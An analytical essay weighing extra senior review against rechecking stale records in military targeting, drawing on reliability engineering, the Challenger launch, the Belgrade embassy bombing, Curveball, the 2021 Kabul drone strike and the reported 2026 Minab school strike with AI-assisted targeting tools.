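After a disaster, leaders have reasons to add people whether or not it helps. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, an analysis of nuclear security after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Sagan (2004) observed that officials need at least to show that they are doing something. Requiring another signature is a quick and visible way to do that. Opponents of another layer can accept that a second reader catches some errors, but they doubt that she will catch many that come from a record both readers use. They also argue that each reviewer may rely on the others, that summaries omit doubts by the time they reach the top, and that information becomes outdated while people wait for approval.

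### One record, many readers

In the invented example of 1,000 proposals, a second reviewer cut the wrong approvals from 10 to 5, on the assumption that the two reviewers erred independently. Now suppose that 16 of the 20 errors are in a database that both reviewers rely on and leave no trace in the file, while the other 4 are visible. Each reviewer still rejects half of the proposals with visible errors and 5% of the sound ones. The first reviewer stops 2 wrong proposals, which leaves 18, and the second stops 1 more, which leaves 17. The second reviewer also rejects about 47 sound proposals, as many as before. To justify the second review, the harm from a wrong approval would have to be about 47 times the benefit of a sound one, compared with 9.3 times in the original example.

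More generally, if a share $c$ of the errors lies in the shared record and each reviewer misses a visible error with probability $q$, the share of errors that gets past $n$ reviewers is

$$c + (1-c)\,q^n$$

Adding reviewers shrinks only the second term. Five reviewers would leave just over 16 wrong approvals here, compared with 0.6 when they erred independently, and they would refuse the same 222 sound proposals.

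These figures somewhat understate the second reviewer's value. A file with a hidden error looks like a sound one, so she would presumably refuse 5% of the files with hidden errors too, by luck. If so, she stops about 1.8 wrong proposals instead of 1, and the break-even falls to about 26. But refusing 5% of files at random would catch as many of the hidden errors.

Reliability engineers call the equivalent problem common-cause failure, in which one event disables several components that were supposed to back each other up. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, explains that if two components each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing over some period, the chance that both fail is 1 in 100 million, but only if the failures are independent. In June 1982, volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways Boeing 747 over the Indian Ocean. The aviation industry had thought a four-engine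 failure so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of one as an instrument fault.

Two reviewers with one file are more like the guidance computers on the first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5, in June 1996. The guidance software produced a number too large for the main computer to handle, so that computer shut down and passed control to its backup. The backup was identical and had the same data, so it shut down a few milliseconds later, and the rocket broke up.

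A defender of senior review can fairly reply that a general is not an identical copy of a captain. Downer describes two ways engineers guard against failures with a common cause. Under design diversity, they build the backup differently from the original. Under functional diversity, they also give it different inputs, as when US Navy navigators compare a satellite position with the ship's bearing from known landmarks. A general who reads a captain's file brings something like design diversity, since her experience may lead her to weigh the same facts differently. That could help with the 4 visible errors, but for the other 16 she needs a different input, which she may get by asking about things outside the file.

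Backups with different designs are not necessarily independent either. According to Downer, experiments suggest that they make a system safer than identical backups do, but less safe than it would be if the components were independent. Officers who trained at the same schools and served in the same commands may likewise see the same things as normal.

The strength of this argument therefore depends on how many errors are hidden. Ignoring refusals that stop an error by luck, the break-even for the second reviewer is $9.3/(1-c)$, where $c$ is the share of errors that are in the shared record. If half are, the break-even is about 19. The share of hidden errors for real targets is unknown, and the 16 in 20 is only an illustration. Minab may have had both kinds of error, since the stale label was hidden but the reported alerts were visible.

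### Reviewers who rely on each other

The engineering paper *Redundancy Killers* points out that two failures can be linked because an outside event caused both or because one caused the other. A stale database acts like the outside event. Reviewers can also cause each other's failures, since one reviewer's approval gives the next a reason to check less carefully.

*The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, by Leveson, Allen and Storey, examines the 1994 accident in which two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters in the no-fly zone over northern Iraq. *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle* (Carroll, 2004) describes how the check depended on the second pilot independently confirming the helicopters' identity. He could not get a clear view and said only that he saw two helicopters. Each pilot assumed that the other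 had identified them correctly. Both were looking at the helicopters themselves rather than an old record, so current information does not help much if the person consulting it trusts someone else's reading.

Sagan's paper lists this reliance as one of three ways redundancy can reduce safety. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints long passages from the paper.

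**Common-mode error.** An added component can cause the others to fail. In an example of Downer's, an aircraft can fly on one engine, each engine has a 1 in 10 chance of failing during a flight, and 1 in 10 of those failures is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. The chance of losing the aircraft is about 2.8% with two engines and 3.9% with four. The extra engines make it less likely that all will stop but more likely that one will explode. A senior reviewer could similarly weaken every check below her by letting the staff know early that she wants a yes.

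People put in less effort when they believe that others will make up for it, a problem known as **social shirking**. Sagan notes that engineers' theory of redundancy leaves this out because mechanical backups are unaware of each other. Norman, in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), suspects that shirking contributed to the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which apparently had switches installed upside down although more than 100 people had taken part in reviews. But even diligent reviewers would have missed the error if they had all checked the switches against the same faulty drawing, so the crash is weak evidence for shirking in particular.

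**Overcompensation.** People who feel safer take more risks. A planner might nominate a site on thinner evidence because a general will look at it later. Suppose each reviewer independently misses half of the wrong proposals. A single reviewer would approve 10 of 20 wrong proposals. If adding a second reviewer led staff to submit 40 wrong proposals instead, 10 would still pass both reviews.

Adding a second reviewer lets more errors through only if both reviewers shirk and the shirking is fairly severe. In the original example, if each reviewer stopped about 29% of the wrong proposals instead of half, together they would approve 10, as many as one careful reviewer would. The same threshold applies to the visible errors when others are hidden. If only one reviewer slackens and the other still stops half, the pair never does worse than the single reviewer.

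Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, made a related reply to Sagan. Sagan had illustrated shirking with guards who are each 75% effective alone and who each lose 15 percentage points for every guard added, so that a force of six is worthless. Bunn instead multiplied each guard's effectiveness by 0.85 for every guard added, and the force no longer collapsed. If any one guard can stop the attack, the force's effectiveness then peaks at about 92% with five guards. Even on Sagan's assumption, a second guard raises the force's effectiveness from 75% to 84%, and it starts to fall only with the third. Bunn added that larger groups make some protections possible, such as a rule that nobody may be alone with critical equipment.

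Bunn pointed out that there was no public data on the strength of these effects and proposed measuring them in mock attacks. An organisation could test its reviewers similarly by slipping files with known errors into their queue. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a simple security system with a growing number of guards and found support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including common-mode error. The simulation used Sagan's hypotheses, so it shows what would follow from them more than how people behave. Better evidence has to come from observing people at work, such as two nurses checking the same drug.

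### Doubts that do not reach the top

Suppose a written doubt has a 70% chance of surviving each time staff condense the file for the next level. After three rounds, it has a 34% chance of reaching the top. A new reviewer above that level would have the most authority to act on the doubt, but only a 24% chance of seeing it.

The launch of the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986 is the best-documented case. The shuttle broke apart soon after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard, because two rubber O-rings failed to seal a joint in one of its solid rocket boosters and hot gas escaped. Most of what follows comes from testimony to the Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the accident.

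NASA reviewed Challenger's readiness to launch at four levels. The contractors, at Level IV, certified in writing that their parts were ready. NASA's project managers reviewed the certificates at Level III, the shuttle programme manager at Level II, and the associate administrator for space flight at Level I. The boosters' maker, Morton Thiokol, and the project managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center had known for years that gas sometimes eroded the O-rings in the boosters' joints. After even the backup ring was eroded on one flight, a formal constraint applied to every launch from July 1985. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, waived it for six flights in a row. Officials at Levels I and II knew of neither the constraint nor the waivers. The Rogers Commission found no mention of the O-ring problem in the several inches of paper from Challenger's readiness reviews.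 In its chapter on the history of the design, the Commission also reported that NASA had played down the joint problems in management briefings as the problems grew.

On the afternoon before the launch, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the temperature might fall as low as 18°F overnight. Cold makes an O-ring stiffer and slower to seal. That evening they advised NASA by teleconference not to launch unless the O-rings were at 53°F or warmer. The coldest earlier flight, in January 1985, had been at 53°F and had left the worst soot beyond the first ring. The evidence was incomplete. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, said he could not quantify the risk, and someone pointed out that soot had also got past a ring on a launch at 75°F.

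Mulloy rejected the reasoning. George Hardy, a deputy director at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior Thiokol manager present, then asked Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers decided without the engineers to recommend a launch. Lund later testified that they had been trying to prove the booster would fail, whereas they normally had to prove it was ready. Nobody spoke when a Marshall manager asked whether anyone on the line disagreed.

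Around 11:30 that night, Mulloy and his superior, Stanley Reinartz, telephoned the programme manager, Arnold Aldrich, about ice on the launch pad and the ships that would recover the boosters, but did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy later said he considered the matter a Level III issue that had been resolved at that level. At about five in the morning, they told William Lucas, Marshall's director, that Thiokol had raised a concern about the cold and that it had been settled. Lucas also learned that some people at Thiokol had at first advised against launching below 53°F, but he saw a signed recommendation to launch. He was outside the launch decision chain and passed nothing on. At nine, the management team discussed the ice. Aldrich, Jesse Moore at Level I, the launch director and the head of the Kennedy Space Center testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections.

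Two levels above Marshall could have stopped the launch, but neither heard about the dispute. Another level above Moore might have added little, because anyone there would have depended on Moore to hear about it.

The Challenger decision also provides the best argument for senior review. The Rogers Commission thought it highly unlikely that the officials would have launched if they had known all the facts, and the launch director said the same under questioning. On that view, NASA needed its senior reviewers to get the engineers' original objections. This would have taken little effort, since the evening's presentation ran to about 14 charts. In February 1986, the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says* quoted a call for a process that makes people take stands and keeps a record of them. A rule that senior reviewers must receive every written objection unedited, even after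 someone has resolved it, would serve the same purpose, but they would then have to read many objections that turned out to be minor.

There is reason to doubt that they would have refused to launch. They testified after seven deaths, when few people would have said that they would have launched anyway. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Diane Vaughan, a sociologist who studied the decision for years, attributes it partly to knowledge scattered among separate groups and partly to what she calls the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to accept results that once counted as faults. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that engineers added heat-resistant putty to the joints, and that NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk because the shuttle kept returning.

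In a later chapter for a NASA history of spaceflight, Vaughan explains why the warnings had so little effect. Some were mixed, because a damaged ring might be followed by a flight with little or no damage. Others were weak, because they came from conditions that seemed unlikely to recur. Still others were so frequent that people took them as a sign that the shuttle was working as predicted. If an official at Level I had heard the full argument, it would have come from an organisation that had accepted O-ring erosion for years. Mulloy and Hardy heard the full argument and favoured launching.

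Sagan interprets the same night as a case of overcompensation. In the passages that Farnam Street reprints, he says that Thiokol's managers changed their minds when a Marshall official reminded them of the second O-ring, without considering that the cold could stiffen both rings. That makes the case a common-cause failure as well. Vaughan's and Sagan's accounts differ on the managers' reasoning, but both imply limits to what forwarding the objections could have achieved. A senior reviewer may never hear of a doubt, or may hear it and share the assumptions of the people who dismissed it.

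A rule about forwarding objections would not have carried the Minab analyst's remark to a commander, since it apparently never entered the target file.

### How quickly a correct record goes out of date

Review takes time, and a record that is right when the review begins may be wrong when it ends. Suppose that a correct record has a constant chance $\lambda$ per unit of time of becoming wrong. The chance that it is still right after a time $t$ is $e^{-\lambda t}$, so the chance that it has become wrong is

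$$1 - e^{-\lambda t}$$

In an invented example, a building changes use on average once every 50 years (a rate of 2% a year), and a mobile missile launcher moves on average once every two hours (0.5 an hour).

| Time since the record was right | Chance that the building's use has changed | Chance that the launcher has moved |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.00004% | 8% |
| 2 hours | 0.0005% | 63% |
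| 2 days | 0.01% | almost 100% |
| 1 month | 0.2% | almost 100% |
| 10 years | 18% | almost 100% |

The objection to another layer is very strong for the launcher, because after a two-hour review the location would be wrong more often than right, however good the reviewer's judgement. If the approver must be senior, she needs to watch the same live information as the crew.

Building records change so slowly that the delay from another review would make few of them out of date. Among 1,000 buildings, about a tenth of one record would go out of date during a two-day review, while about 181 would already be wrong if they had gone unchecked for ten years. Even if one senior officer took a month, fewer than two would go out of date in that time. At Minab, the site had changed about a decade before the strike, so a few more days would hardly have mattered. In medicine, delay similarly matters less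 for a patient's allergy list, which may stay correct for years, than for a blood pressure reading, which can mislead within the hour.

The formula applies only if the rate stays constant, which is doubtful in a war. Once bombing starts, soldiers leave their barracks and families shelter in buildings that had other uses. If the rate for buildings rose to 2% a day, about 39 of the 1,000 records would become wrong during a two-day review. A slow review of fixed targets therefore adds the fewest errors when it is done before the fighting begins.

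Delay can do harm even when no record goes out of date. An enemy may use the time, and Norman warns in *With safety and security, more can be less* that the most dedicated workers will get around safety rules that stop them from finishing their work. For example, planners who have to wait days for a signature might start labeling routine targets urgent. But waiting sometimes removes the danger. On the afternoon before the Challenger launch, Thiokol first thought NASA should wait until noon or later the next day, when the air would be warmer.

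## The case for rechecking the information instead

People who hold the third position would put the effort into an independent check of the record instead of another review. Another reviewer can read a file for two days without learning that the building it describes has changed, while an analyst of any rank with a new photograph might find out in an hour.

In the invented example, 16 of the 20 wrong proposals rest on hidden errors in a shared database, and adding a second reviewer stopped only one more wrong proposal. Suppose all 16 errors are in 200 records that nobody has checked for over five years. If analysts obtain new images of those 200 sites, a fifth of the total, and recognise 80% of the errors, they remove about 13 wrong proposals. The first reviewer still stops 2 of the 4 proposals with visible errors, so about 5 wrong proposals get through instead of 18. Two strict reviewers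 did as well only when their errors were independent.

Analysts can misread new images too. If they wrongly withdraw 2% of the 184 sound proposals they recheck, they lose about 4, or 0.3 for each wrong proposal they remove. The second reviewer lost about 47 sound proposals for each wrong one removed.

These figures depend on the errors being in the records the analysts check. If the analysts picked 200 records at random, they would remove only 2 or 3 wrong proposals. Choosing records by age works better than choosing at random, but it still misses errors. If buildings change use at 2% a year, a record has about a 10% chance of being wrong after five years, so 16 errors in 200 old records is plausible. But the other 800 records, with an average age of one year, would then contain about 16 more errors, rather than none as in the example.

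### Expiry dates

US doctrine already tells each command to limit the age of the intelligence behind a listed target. The hard part is choosing the limit. Suppose that analysts recheck each building every $T$ years, always correctly, and spread the work evenly. If buildings change use at a rate $\lambda$, the share of records that are stale at any moment is

$$1-\frac{1-e^{-\lambda T}}{\lambda T}$$

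For short intervals this is close to $\lambda T/2$. With 1,000 buildings and a rate of 2% a year, the choice looks like this:

| Years between rechecks | Rechecks per year | Stale records at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 2 | 500 | 20 |
| 5 | 200 | 48 |
| 10 | 100 | 94 |

Halving the interval between checks doubles the work and roughly halves the number of stale records. The five-year interval the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended for aimpoints would leave 48 stale records, so an expiry date alone does not make a target list safe to use for strikes.

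An entry's age should be counted from the last time someone compared it with evidence newer than the entry. Staff reviewed the Minab building several times after 2019. If each review had reset the count, the record would have looked current on the day of the strike.

### Blocks instead of warnings

*知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), the Chinese news agency Xinhua's summary of CNN's July report, reports that both MIDB and MARS carried such a rule, under which staff had to update information on Iranian targets before using it. Commanders could proceed anyway, and CNN's sources said they did. With a block, the software would not send an expired record for approval until someone attached a recent image and recorded what it showed.

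Most old records are still right, so a block mainly holds up sound proposals. In the example, it would stop 184 sound proposals and 16 wrong ones. If the rechecks took a week, a commander could not strike almost a fifth of her sound targets on the opening day. Some exceptions are reasonable, such as when the enemy is about to launch missiles from the site, but if the commander can lift the block with one click, it goes back to being only a warning.

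One solution is to let only a senior person with no responsibility for the timetable lift the block, one target at a time and with a written reason. If analysts recheck 160 of the 200 sites, she has 40 files to decide on, which takes less than seven hours at ten minutes each. That is a much better use of her seniority than having her read all 1,000. She would still have to withstand a lot of pressure. 袁 reports that the Pentagon's leaders pressed officers to supply targets quickly just before the war and for weeks after it began.

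### A new image before approval

A building's use can change the week after its record is rechecked, so staff could also look at a new image of every fixed target shortly before approving it. Centcom officers reportedly skipped this step at Minab. According to Just Security, they created the coordinates from old Defense Intelligence Agency data without comparing it with current imagery.

A suitable image would have been easy to find. 袁 mentions one from December 2025 that apparently shows many people playing in the schoolyard. Officials explained such omissions to The New York Times (2026) by saying that staff sometimes do not verify information in the opening days of a war. Human Rights Watch (2026) replied that the US military must take all feasible precautions to avoid harming civilians and clearly had not done so. Looking at one commercial image is clearly feasible, and although looking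 at 1,000 in a few days is harder, the administration had been planning the war for weeks.

Analysts should see the old and new images side by side, so that a new wall stands out. Software could compare the images for every fixed target, so that the check doesn't depend on a reviewer noticing something odd. Albergotti reported that military AI mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets, so this would be a change of emphasis.

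Overhead imagery does not show some changes. If a clinic opens on the third floor of a ministry, the roof looks the same, and a photograph of an Iranian school taken on a Friday, when schools are closed, shows an empty playground. For sites like these, analysts need other sources, such as a business listing or a person who knows the street.

### Links between databases

The 2019 remark about the Minab school was in a tool that was not connected to the targeting database. Linking the two could have attached the remark to the target's entry, where every later reviewer could have read it. Staff could also link the database to public sources. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a proposal to automatically compare targets with services such as Google Maps and send any anomalies to a person. This would probably have caught the Minab error, since the school had been online for years.

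If the comparison wrongly flagged 5% of the 980 sound proposals in the example, analysts would have 49 extra files to examine. Public maps also go out of date, and an enemy who knew about the comparison could label a barracks as a clinic on one. Analysts should therefore look more closely at a mismatch instead of automatically removing the target.

Linked databases can also share errors. If one database copies a label from another, a reviewer who consults both may mistake their agreement for confirmation. Each fact needs a note of where it came from and when.

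People also need permission to read what the link delivers. CNN's sources said that the Pentagon and Centcom have increasingly used classification powers to restrict even basic planning details that the services used to share. If the system passes a remark to a reviewer who lacks the right clearance, the remark will be lost, just as the 2019 one was.

### Someone whose job is to disprove the case

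On 29 August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, including seven children, even though the people who ordered it had live video. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 US service members and many more Afghans at the city's airport. US forces followed a white Toyota Corolla for about eight hours and concluded that the driver was preparing another attack. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation.

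That November, the Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, presented his review of the strike. He found no violation of law and attributed the mistake to errors in execution, poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. The video showed a child at the site about two minutes before the launch, though Said stressed that a viewer would have had to look carefully to see the child.

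Said recommended better sharing of information during an operation, a review of how strike teams check for civilians, and measures against confirmation bias. One of his suggestions was a red team, a group that sits with the strike team to question its conclusions.

The Kabul strike is a serious problem for the simplest version of the third position. The team misread images that were only seconds old, so a rule requiring fresh imagery would have changed nothing. A red team might have asked what an aid worker's day would look like on the same video, but it would have had to start hours before the strike, because two minutes leave little time to argue. It would also have needed independent information, such as the name of the office where the car stopped, since sceptics with only the same video can end up agreeing with everyone else.

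At Minab, too, confidence in the military label remained high as intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders all looked at the target, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, which summarises Bloomberg's account of the Pentagon investigation. As far as is known, none of them searched for the school online, but an outsider ordered to find evidence against the label would have had a reason to do so.

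The Pentagon had people who did something close to this. Its 2022 Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response plan introduced more detailed planning, maps of where civilians were, and investigations after strikes, according to an article carried by the news aggregator Newswav. A civilian-harm team is in one sense another layer, since it looks at a target that others have already prepared, but it can check independently because it starts from the people around the site instead of the label in the database.

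Cutting Centcom's team from ten people to one made it almost impossible to recheck the information for a target list as long as the one for Iran. If the team had ten eight-hour days to check 1,000 targets, ten people could spend 48 minutes on each, while one person would have less than five. Even if expiry dates narrowed the list to 200, one person would have only 24 minutes for each target.

Critics of the 2022 plan argued that the military already applied the law of war and that extra review made it less effective in battle. Applying the law of war does not help with stale information, because the lawyers rely on the same label. The critics may be right about effectiveness, but this is hard to judge because there seems to be no public count of how many errors the teams caught or how many sound strikes they delayed.

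An outsider also needs protection. After the US struck Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, the Defense Intelligence Agency assessed that the strikes had not destroyed Iran's capabilities, contradicting President Trump's claim. CNN reported that this angered the White House and Hegseth, and that the agency's director, Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his job. CNN's sources linked that episode to the missing review of the intelligence behind the Minab strike, saying that senior leaders did not want a repeat. People who have seen this happen may hesitate to volunteer for a red team.

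### What Central Command changed after Minab

Most of what is known about the changes comes from other outlets' summaries of a Bloomberg report from about 22 September 2026. According to the fuller summary, The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, Palantir worked with Centcom and the Pentagon office responsible for Maven on dozens of modifications to the software. It can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and help analysts decide whether a building has a military or civilian use. An unnamed source quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* said Palantir built the new tools to find facts that would disqualify a target, along with inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed.

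Centcom also added open-source intelligence on civilian activity around potential targets and strengthened its procedures for reviewing and refreshing planned targets before a strike. The summaries omit what the stronger procedures require, such as how recent an image must be, and whether a flag from Maven blocks a target or only warns about it. The effect of a flag is the most important missing detail, given CNN's account of the ignored alerts.

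Neither The Yeshiva World nor 72news.ru's *Военные США изменили работу ИИ после удара по школе в Иране*, a Russian summary of the same report, mentions a new senior approval step. Pentagon officials stressed only that human commanders still make the decision to strike. So there is no public evidence that Centcom added a senior reviewer, and the changes it reportedly made nearly all involve rechecking information. This is fairly weak evidence about what Centcom did, because the stronger procedures could include approval at a higher rank and it may have made other changes it has not disclosed.

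The choice of a software fix is even weaker evidence that rechecking works. No test results for the new functions are public, and an organisation may choose such a fix because it is easy to buy. According to 72news.ru, some defence officials privately think the chance of another Minab is still high.

People who recheck information may not know exactly what went wrong. In July, CNN's sources said Centcom had "locked down" the interviews from the Minab investigation so only a handful of officers could see them, although the material could have helped commanders who were still launching strikes.

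### Scarce images, uncorrected records and too much trust

Rechecking takes more work than a second review. If it takes two hours to obtain and study images of one site, 200 sites take 400 hours, or ten analysts for a week. A second reviewer who spent ten minutes on each of the roughly 950 files that the first one passed would need about 160 hours. Rechecking is still more efficient in the example, at about 31 hours for each wrong proposal removed instead of 160, but an organisation must have the 400 hours available. Before a war, the same satellites and analysts are also needed to find missile launchers, which took priority over buildings in the Iranian update. Commercial images and public listings ease the shortage of satellites but not of analysts.

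Correcting the record is a separate job from finding the error. The Yeshiva World notes that Maven cannot change the military's authoritative databases. If Maven flags a school and a planner drops it from one target list, the database still lists it as a naval facility, so it could appear on a later list or reach a planner who uses other software. The flag would have to trigger a change request to the organisation that owns the entry, and someone there would have to act on it. The questions about analysts' concerns in the letter from Senator Kaine's office apply equally to concerns raised by software.

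More data does not guarantee that anyone finds the relevant fact. Centcom's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. The Minab site still went through the targeting process under its old label, according to The New Indian Express, although Maven's exact role in the strike remains contested. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that the debate should cover how AI can amplify existing failures, not only whether it makes isolated mistakes. A wrong label that once misled one planner can now enter a list of 1,000 targets within minutes.

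Staff may also check less because they expect the software to check for them, as some at Centcom reportedly did before the strike. In the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London research institute, warns that people may rely too much on such systems and fail to double-check their recommendations. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that critics at a September hearing in Washington also warned that AI targeting may be too fast for people to authenticate.

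Checking only the sites that Maven flags could cancel the benefit of the new tools. Suppose that analysts working by hand would find 80% of the 16 hidden errors, that Maven would find 60%, and that the two err independently. Together they would miss about 1 error. But if the analysts check only the sites that Maven flags, they would miss at least 6, compared with about 3 when working by hand. Centcom could guard against this by having analysts recheck a random sample of the sites that Maven did not flag, which would also let it estimate how many errors Maven misses.

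Earlier military use of AI gives some reason for caution. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that early use of AI in US targeting in Somalia reduced harm to civilians, and reported that harm rose when the AI was introduced. This does not show that the AI caused the rise, since the number and kind of strikes may also have changed. The early tools also differed from functions designed to look for reasons not to strike.

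## Does a later reviewer see anything the first one missed?

The three positions differ first on how many errors a later reviewer will catch once the staff have checked a file. Two well-documented intelligence failures show how little later reviewers found when they relied on the same source as earlier reviewers. Studies of nurses and radiologists measure what a second person adds, but there, too, both people usually look at the same chart or image.

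### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, a US B-2 bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav military supply agency about 300 metres away. Most of the public detail comes from the *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999), CIA director George Tenet's testimony to the House intelligence committee that July. Tenet was explaining his own agency's error, but he was fairly frank about it.

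The CIA had the supply agency's street address, but the bombing required coordinates. In mid-April, staff looked for the address on three maps, dated 1989, 1996 and 1997. None showed the headquarters, and none had the Chinese embassy in the right place. An intelligence officer then estimated the headquarters' position using intersection and resection, but the resulting location was the embassy's. The US military teaches these land navigation techniques for locating distant objects. They give only an approximate position and are unsuitable for aiming bombs.

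Several groups reviewed the target after that. At three CIA meetings that covered it, nobody explained or asked how the officer had found the building. The file therefore carried no warning about the location, and reviewers at US European Command and on the Joint Staff assumed the location was accurate. Their database check compared the coordinates on the target sheet with those an analyst at the government's mapping agency had entered. Tenet called this a circular process, because it compared the location with itself.

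Staff also checked whether the strike might damage any sensitive building nearby. Every database that listed the Chinese embassy gave its pre-1996 address, about four miles away, so the check found nothing. Satellite images showed no flags or seals on the target building.

The location of the headquarters was wrong from the start, while the embassy's address was out of date. Tenet said that a correct embassy address would have exposed the mistake about the headquarters. Even a senior reviewer would not have found either error by rereading the file. But a reviewer could have asked how the staff knew that this was the right building, and an officer with targeting experience would probably have recognised that their answer was inadequate. This supports using an experienced reviewer, though she would have had to ask about something the file left out.

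US officials had visited the embassy at its new address several times, some CIA employees knew where it was, and a 1997 intelligence report mentioned the address in passing. None of those employees took part in the review, because nobody thought the target had anything to do with an embassy.

One officer did doubt the location. He learned of the proposed target by chance and remembered seeing, a few years earlier, that the headquarters was a block away. On 4 May he telephoned an officer at the task force in Naples to say so, and that evening he found information that supported his memory. He left for a training course without passing it on, unaware that the building was already on the strike list. He returned on the afternoon of 7 May and learned that the attack was planned for that night. He could not reach the same officer, and when he reached another, the aircraft was on its way. People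 in Europe later said they had understood him to mean that the building was still a legitimate target, even if it was not the headquarters.

The CIA concluded that the doubt never reached senior managers who might have stopped the strike, and it listed the lack of senior involvement in targeting among its failings. The agency had no written procedure for developing a target on its own, and according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA’s One Choice of Target in War Led to Embassy Blast* (1999), this was the only target it picked in the 11-week campaign. A senior manager could have helped by ordering a delay, but only after hearing from the officer who remembered the right location.

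Most of the corrections Tenet announced concerned information. The mapping and defence intelligence agencies set up faster updates for critical database entries, and government agencies would report whenever a foreign embassy moved. In future conflicts, the United States would ask other governments where their buildings were. He also promised stronger procedures for selecting and validating targets, but did not say who would have to approve them.

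### Curveball and Colin Powell's speech

Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had mobile factories for biological weapons. They relied mainly on an Iraqi asylum seeker in Germany, code-named Curveball. *The Record on Curveball* (Prados, 2007) recounts that German intelligence questioned him and shared its reports with the Defense Intelligence Agency, which shared them with the CIA. The CIA worked from translations and had no direct access to him. The one American who had met him, a defence intelligence official, had doubts about him. After the invasion, investigators found no evidence of the factories.

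The agencies' joint estimate of October 2002 attributed the claim to multiple sources. Curveball had provided about 100 reports, while two others had provided one each. Officials had already judged the fourth source, who came through an Iraqi exile group, to be a fabricator. Either that finding was not passed on or it was not acted on, because the estimate still included his reporting. A senior reader who counted the sources would have seen four, although the claim depended almost entirely on Curveball.

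Analysts also explained away evidence from a different kind of source. When satellite images did not show a mobile factory at a reported site, they concluded that Iraq was hiding it. This is a problem for the third position, because a new source cannot correct a belief if every possible result seems to fit it. The analysts would have needed to decide what result would count against the claim before they looked at the images.

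Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, presented Curveball's claim to the United Nations Security Council on 5 February 2003. He had wanted to use only solid intelligence, and from 29 January he and his staff spent days at CIA headquarters reviewing each item that might go into the speech. Tenet and his deputy, John McLaughlin, took part, and specialists presented the evidence in their fields. Few organisations could find reviewers with more seniority, time or motivation. The review may have removed other weak claims, but it did not remove Curveball's.

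Powell could question the people in the room, but the CIA's weapons analysts had already relied on Curveball in the October estimate and had a stake in his being right. The German service had refused to give the CIA the transcripts of his interviews. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*, the presidential commission that later investigated the failure found that nobody had told Powell about the doubts surrounding Curveball.

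Some CIA officers did have those doubts. Tyler Drumheller, who headed the European division, said that a German intelligence representative had warned him about Curveball in the autumn of 2002. The representative later denied calling Curveball a fabricator and said he had warned only that Curveball was a single source whose information nobody could verify. At a meeting that December, Margaret Henoch, who worked for Drumheller, argued that the CIA should not rely on Curveball. A weapons analyst replied that Curveball's reports were detailed, technically accurate and corroborated. Henoch answered that the corroboration showed only that Curveball had been to the places he described, not that he knew of weapons work there. McLaughlin's assistant, who had called the meeting, deferred to the analyst as the expert on the case and wrote a summary that played down Henoch's objections.

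Accounts differ on whether the doubts reached McLaughlin and Tenet. Drumheller said he warned McLaughlin in person before the speech and Tenet by telephone the night before it. McLaughlin (2005), in *Statement of John E. McLaughlin*, wrote that he had "absolutely no recall" of such a discussion and asked why officers who knew the source was unreliable had passed up so many chances to say so. Tenet remembered the call, but only as a request for a phone number. Prados finds the two men's denials hard to reconcile with the other evidence.

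If Drumheller is right, two very senior people heard the warning and did not act on it. If McLaughlin and Tenet are right, people below them did not pass it on. Powell's review did not fail for lack of rank in either case, but because it needed Henoch present, or at least her written objections.

Henoch and the officer who doubted the Belgrade target both saw more than the official reviewers because they knew something from outside the file, but neither could get the decision changed. Some organisations try to solve this by making disagreement part of someone's job. After the surprise attack of October 1973, Israeli military intelligence set up a review unit whose officers are supposed to argue against the prevailing assessment. Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023 still took Israel by surprise. The unit's officers may have missed the danger too, or they may have seen it and been overruled. Better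 sources would help if they missed it, while requiring commanders to answer each challenge in writing would help if they were overruled. Finding out which happened would require reading the unit's papers from before the attack alongside the replies.

### Two nurses and one chart

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check a drug before the first nurse gives it to a patient, and researchers can count the errors the second nurse catches. The two nurses are usually peers, so this tests whether a second check helps, but not whether the reviewer's seniority matters.

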